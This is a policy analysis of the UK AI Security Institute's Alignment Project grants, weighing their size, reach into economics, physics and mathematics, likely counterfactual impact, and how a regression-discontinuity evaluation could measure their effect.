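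The scheme matters much less to an established nonprofit's budget. FAR.AI, which does safety research and runs events for the field, received over $30 million in commitments in 2025, more than the Alignment Project had at its launch, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). Academics are used to smaller sums. Schmidt Sciences, which also backs the Alignment Project, divided $10 million among 27 safety projects, an average of about £280,000 each, which is somewhat less than AISI's average.

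### Bringing in other disciplines

AISI organised the Alignment Project's agenda by discipline to attract researchers from outside AI safety. If this works, a newcomer with a grant will publish in terms familiar to their own discipline, and colleagues who never applied for a grant will read the work and take up the subject too. That last step matters most to a small fund because it is the only one AISI does not have to pay for.

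The economics grants offer the best evidence so far of what the grants change. Bergemann and colleagues build on their own earlier work, which concerns robust mechanisms and information design, not AI safety. They thank Jacob Pfau, then on AISI's alignment team and now at Resolution, for helpful conversations, so the grant seems to have come with some contact between the fields. Within three months, another economics paper, *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026), cited their paper.

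The same reference list suggests that economists were turning to the subject anyway. It includes a Chicago working paper from May on the race to build artificial general intelligence and a Princeton paper from October called "Interactive Alignment". Nothing in the list connects either paper with AISI. The grants may have sped up a shift that powerful AI models had already started, but the citation would look the same if they had not.

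A second economics grant went to Alex Smolin of the Toulouse School of Economics and Piotr Dworczak of Northwestern University for a project on misalignment and trust between people and AI, according to TSE's *Congratulations to Alex Smolin!* (2026). This brings the number of publicly described projects to 12. Three of the 12 lead organisations (LawZero, Arcadia Impact and the ELLIS Institute, which works on test awareness) seem to have already had AI safety as a main interest. University researchers lead the other nine projects, and most of them are best known for work in economics, physics or statistics.

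Some researchers who are new to alignment have worked in AI before. Amii notes that both of its grantees, Linglong Kong and Bei Jiang, already held chairs from CIFAR's national AI programme. A project on rare failures is a small change for a statistician with such a chair, and a government that wanted to bring in people new to AI would have to fund other researchers.

Other funders now compete for mathematicians in particular. Twelve days after the first conversation, Coefficient Giving approved an initial $10 million to help Fields Medal winner Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute that will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. That grant alone equals more than a quarter of the Alignment Project's funding. ARIA funded mathematicians before Coefficient Giving or the Alignment Project did. Its *Funded projects* lists university teams working on category theory (an abstract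 theory of mathematical structure), probability and formal logic, alongside some independent researchers.

In July 2025, AISI could claim to be one of the few funders asking mathematicians to work on alignment. By the end of 2026, a good mathematician interested in alignment had several possible sources of money. The first round of grants is therefore more likely than a second round to fund work that would not otherwise have happened.

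### Respectability, computing and jobs

Young academics who work on an unfamiliar subject risk applying for permanent jobs where nobody can judge their work. A competitive government grant may reduce that risk, because hiring committees that know nothing about alignment can still assess a candidate's grants. A famous professor's involvement may also help.

*The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026), a study of American-style doctoral admissions, reports that applicants who want to change discipline are at a disadvantage. It also gives suggestive evidence that a recommendation letter from someone who publishes in the target field removes about three-quarters of that disadvantage. If this holds for AI safety, an economist with one serious alignment paper could help several students enter the field by writing their letters.

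In the same study, students who changed discipline and enrolled were less likely to graduate and no more likely to produce exceptional papers. Some of them may have lacked training, which an alignment grant would not have paid for.

There is little direct evidence that AISI has made alignment research respectable. Researchers at 466 institutions applied, but many of them may already have been willing to propose an alignment project to their employers. Universities and institutes including Stanford and Toulouse published news about their winners, as they do for most prizes. Promotions, courses and permanent posts would be better evidence, but these take years.

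Funding for staff and computing has a more direct effect. The UK AI Security Institute has not published how many projects received its cloud computing credits, and some teams, such as those proving theorems, may not need them.

King's College London's job advertisement *Postdoctoral Research Associate/Fellow Technical AI Safety* (2026) offered a salary of between £45,031 and £63,350 a year. If pension, tax and university overheads bring the full cost to about £90,000 a year, an average Alignment Project award of £450,000 pays for one postdoc for five years, or two for two and a half years. Sixty such awards would noticeably increase the number of junior jobs in this small field.

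But Open Philanthropy paid for the King's post. It also paid for the post advertised in University of Oxford's *Postdoctoral Research Assistant in AI + Security* (2026), a contract that runs until the end of 2027 and can be extended only if more funding appears. The same search found no advertisement for a post funded by an AISI grant. This proves little about whether the winners used their grants to employ researchers, since they may have kept on existing staff and old advertisements disappear from the web. The two posts do show that a philanthropy was already filling the role in Britain that AISI's grants were supposed to fill.

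### The price of changing a scientist's direction

In *Scientist led or mission oriented* (2019), the economist Kyle Myers of Harvard Business School measured what it takes to move researchers to a new topic. He studied competitions in which the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) set aside $2–3 million for projects on a narrow subject, such as brain tumours in children. He compared scientists whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of winning differed because of unrelated limits on the NIH's budget. Simply comparing winners with losers would have partly measured how good the winners were to begin with.

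The winners later published more than the unsuccessful applicants, and the winners' papers were closer to the competition's brief. Both effects faded after four to five years.

Myers also used scientists' decisions about which competitions to enter to estimate how much money it would take to change their research direction. If many scientists pass up a generous competition far from their own work and enter a less generous one nearby, their choices show roughly how much money would make up for the distance. He concluded that a scientist would expect about $4 million (£3 million) to make a 30% change in direction, more than the NIH awards under any of its common grants. An earlier version of the work estimated that a smaller change, which Myers called "qualitatively small", would take an extra $1 million a year, four times the usual funding, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's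 *The elasticity of science* (2018).

*The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) puts the cost of changing the direction of a scientist's work by 30% at £3 million. The Alignment Project could have paid for nine such changes, but it spread its money over 60 projects. Its largest possible grant is about a third of Myers's figure, and its average grant is about 15%. The paper's abstract gives the cost "in expectation", which implies that the figure allows for the risk of not winning a grant. If so, the gap is wider, because 60 winners from 800 applications made the expected award only about £34,000 per applicant.

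These prices probably do not carry over exactly to AISI's grants. If they did, the grants would have bought very small changes, or gone to people who were already close to alignment. But a biomedical scientist who changes subject may have to replace equipment, animals and trained staff, whereas an economist needs a few months of reading and some help from a colleague. Theorists in most fields also have smaller grants than NIH laboratories, so £450,000 should pay for more of their time. And AISI does not need researchers to switch fields completely. Bergemann and Morris can write an alignment paper this year and an auction paper next year.

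Myers does not regard the high cost of directed funding as an argument against it. In the published version, the extra cost of targeted grants may be more than offset because they attract more productive scientists. AISI would benefit from this effect, since its known grant winners include some very eminent people.

He also pointed out that almost no funder pays scientists simply to change subject. Grants pay for research and papers, on the assumption that the applicant can start at once. AISI made the same choice when it ruled out spending on training. It might be cheaper to recruit outsiders by paying a few dozen of them £20,000 each to spend a term learning the subject, then offering project grants to those who found a good question.

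Hill, Yin and colleagues also found a "pivot penalty", a steep fall in the impact of researchers' work the further they move from what they did before. Their main analysis covers 25.8 million papers published between 1970 and 2015 and 1.7 million US patents, according to a summary by Nature Asia. Bigger moves led to papers that were harder to publish, gathered fewer citations and were less likely to reach the top 5% of cited work.

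A study of research during the Covid-19 pandemic provides the closest parallel to alignment, since scientists from many fields rushed to an urgent subject. Covid papers did well on the whole because everyone wanted information, but they did worse the further their authors had moved from their usual fields. By analogy, a physicist's alignment paper might attract attention because the topic is fashionable and still be weaker than the physicist's usual work.

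The pivot penalty may matter less here. In The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), a reviewer complained that the researchers had not explored the benefits of pivoting enough and had used journals instead of fields in the analysis. If distance is defined by journals, an economist who applies familiar economics to AI may count as having barely moved, and so would face little of the penalty. AISI's preference for people who bring their own methods therefore looks sensible.

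Staying on the same topic can also reduce a researcher's impact when a field is changing fast. Machine-learning researchers who kept to their old topics after deep learning took over in 2013 went on producing papers, but with less impact, according to *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025). Career stage may matter too. In *Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics*, the most productive scientists switched topics less than average in their first 12 years or so, and more than average later on. Neither study proves that switching caused the results, since struggling young scientists may change topic because the first one went badly. Still, the pattern supports giving grants to senior professors and being careful with their students, who would bear more of the risk.

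### Would the work have happened anyway?

AISI's grants probably lead to the least additional research at nonprofits that already study AI safety. For example, if Coefficient Giving would have covered the whole cost of the midtraining study by Baines and colleagues, AISI's share only freed Coefficient Giving's money for something else. Coefficient Giving says it has more promising projects than there are people to work on them, and that its growth is limited mostly by a shortage of grantmaking staff, so the freed money might sit unspent for a while.

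The shortage of grantmakers is also the best argument for AISI's schemes, because an open competition adds people who can read proposals. According to *AI safety funder bulletin*, Coefficient Giving usually finds its grantees through its own research rather than through applications. An economist with no connection to the safety community might never come to its attention, but could apply to AISI's open call. On this reasoning, grants to outsiders are the most valuable, and AISI could support more work that would otherwise go unfunded by reserving a share of a future round for people with no previous safety funding.

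The grants may also move scarce people around within the field. A good researcher who takes a grant to work on debate may drop a project on detecting biological misuse, and AISI's staff spend hours giving advice that they could have spent testing models. The known university winners mostly take time away from economics, physics and statistics, which can spare a few people more easily than AI safety can. AISI's specialists are harder to replace, especially now that some have left.

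The grants also favour researchers who share AISI's view of the problem. Myers's results suggest that funding changes what researchers study as well as how they describe it, since the winners' papers moved towards the funder's topic. In Britain, funders' views are rather uniform, because ARIA's programme also looks for mathematical guarantees, and the two funds together total £86 million. A British academic who thinks safety depends mostly on company culture or law has fewer places to apply.

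UK AISI can reply that it chose areas the safety community neglects and accepted proposals from outside its list. Coefficient Giving's much larger budget also limits AISI's influence, and researchers who reject both funders' views of AI safety can still apply to the ordinary research councils. The reply is strongest for theory, which companies neglect, and weakest for areas AISI favours, such as debate.

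### What happens when a grant ends

A one-off grant can leave a team without funding when it ends. A postdoc who joins a two-year project in 2026 will need another job in 2028, and the professor may go back to studying auctions. If Myers's figure of four to five years holds, most of the change in direction from the February 2026 awards would have worn off by about 2031. AISI made this problem worse by dropping the second round.

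A grant also helps its holder win the next one. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* discusses a study in which applicants just above the funding cutoff in one competition later collected more than twice as much funding as those just below it. Winners had more resources to spend on applying, and losers stopped applying. Alignment grantees also face a better funding market than their predecessors did, with Coefficient Giving's commitments roughly tripling in a year. ARIA already marks several of its theory projects as closed, so some of the mathematicians on them will be looking for new grants in the same market.

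The competition may also have discouraged some of the applicants AISI rejected, most of whom got no feedback. Someone who had never worked on alignment, spent a week on an application and got a one-line refusal may conclude that the field does not want outsiders. Press releases report the 60 teams recruited but not the number of applicants discouraged.

How long the grants' effect needs to last depends on how soon one expects dangerous AI. If the next four years are decisive, as many at Resolution fear, a change that wears off by 2031 is hardly a problem, except for postdocs who need a career. If the timeline is longer, funding permanent posts would be better than funding projects.

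### Too much for alignment, or far too little

Some critics of AI safety think that work on future systems takes money and attention from harms people suffer now, such as unfair decisions, surveillance and fraud. The critique *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* made a version of this complaint about AISI's renaming. The sums partly support it. AISI budgeted £4 million for research on AI in hospitals, workplaces and courts, less than half of what ministers had promised, and about £27 million went to alignment.

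The alignment grants did not necessarily take money from research on present problems, because much of the £27 million came from donors who gave it for alignment. OpenAI is very unlikely to have given its £5.6 million to a study of how trade unions bargain over AI. Some of the alignment projects should also help with present problems, since chatbots' rare failures and misplaced trust in their answers already affect users. But the critics are right about the taxpayers' share. Ministers could have spent it on either subject, and they have not explained how they chose.

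Others think the sum is absurdly small, and their argument is mostly about speed. Resolution argues that universities and small nonprofits do good alignment research, but at "academic speed", while developers with far more resources race ahead. A developer can train a new model in the months a university may need to recruit one postdoc. Myers's prices also support this view, since they suggest that a funder who wants a real change of direction should make fewer, larger grants.

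However, money is no longer what AI safety lacks most. Coefficient Giving is limited by a shortage of people, and if the UK gave AISI's grants programme ten times the money in 2027, it would soon run out of specialists to judge proposals. Small grants also test many people cheaply. Out of 60 teams, perhaps ten will find that they are good at alignment research and want to continue, and nobody could predict which ten. It would be a mistake to run this test without having larger grants ready for the teams that do well.

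### How to measure the effect

The most useful comparison is between the proposals AISI only just funded and those that only just missed. Suppose the panel scored the 101 full proposals out of 100 and funded everything above 62. A proposal with 63 is probably no better than one with 61, so if the two teams' work differs a few years later, the grant is the likely reason. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design.

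Comparing proposals just above and just below the funding cutoff depends on the funder having kept to the ranking. *Advancing biomedical science through investments in elite training* applies this design to research fellowships. The design is most reliable when most proposals are funded in order of score, and less so when officials pass over high-scoring proposals for ones that fit their priorities. AISI's selection board made the final decisions and may have passed over some high-scoring proposals, for instance to balance the disciplines. To check this, an evaluator would need the scores and the board's reasons, neither of which AISI has published.

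The samples are also small, with 60 winners and 41 near misses. If about half of all the teams were still working on alignment five years later, the rates for the two groups would have to differ by about 20 percentage points for the difference to be statistically significant. If the evaluator compared only the 15 teams closest to the line on each side, the gap would have to be about 36 points.

A larger study, *Impact of the KL2/Catalyst Medical Research Investigator Training (CMeRIT) Program*, examined a Harvard training scheme for medical researchers. Of the 65 award-holders whom the evaluators could follow, 72% later won NIH funding, compared with 58% of 180 rejected applicants. The difference was barely statistically significant. Award-holders published 2.94 papers a year, compared with 2.77 for rejected applicants. An evaluation of the Alignment Project could therefore find no clear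 effect even if the grants worked fairly well, so it should combine the numbers with interviews.

Counting papers and citations would be a risky way to judge the grants in any case. *Early-career setback and future career impact* compared young NIH applicants who narrowly won funding with those who narrowly lost. The losers received $0.29 million less from the NIH over the next five years, yet their later work outperformed the winners'. The funding gap had closed by the second five years. This doesn't necessarily mean that refusing money improves science, because some losers may have given up research, leaving a tougher group to be counted, and others may have learned from the failure. An evaluator of AISI's schemes would have to track applicants who left research as well as those who stayed.

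The near misses also had a research sponsor's advice, so measuring the effect of that advice would require another comparison group, such as teams that narrowly missed the shortlist, if the sponsors kept scores. The money reserved for Canada allows another comparison, closer to Myers's. If a Canadian proposal could win with a score that would have failed from another country, or fail with one that would have won, then teams of similar quality got different results because of luck with budgets.

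What to count follows from the aims. For each team the evaluator would want to know:

- whether the proposed project went ahead, and who paid for it
- how much of the team's later work concerns alignment, compared with the five years before the application
- which students and postdocs joined, and where they went next
- whether other researchers in the same department or discipline took up the subject

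A survey in 2028 would cover the end of the longer grants, and a second in 2031 would show whether the effect had faded, as it did at the NIH. The survey would cost little compared with £27 million. AISI already has half of the data in the grantees' monthly reports, and successful Challenge Fund applicants must also supply what it calls "non-financial performance metrics". It has no such reports from the teams it rejected, and people are easier to trace and more willing to answer questions in the first year or two after a refusal than in the fifth.
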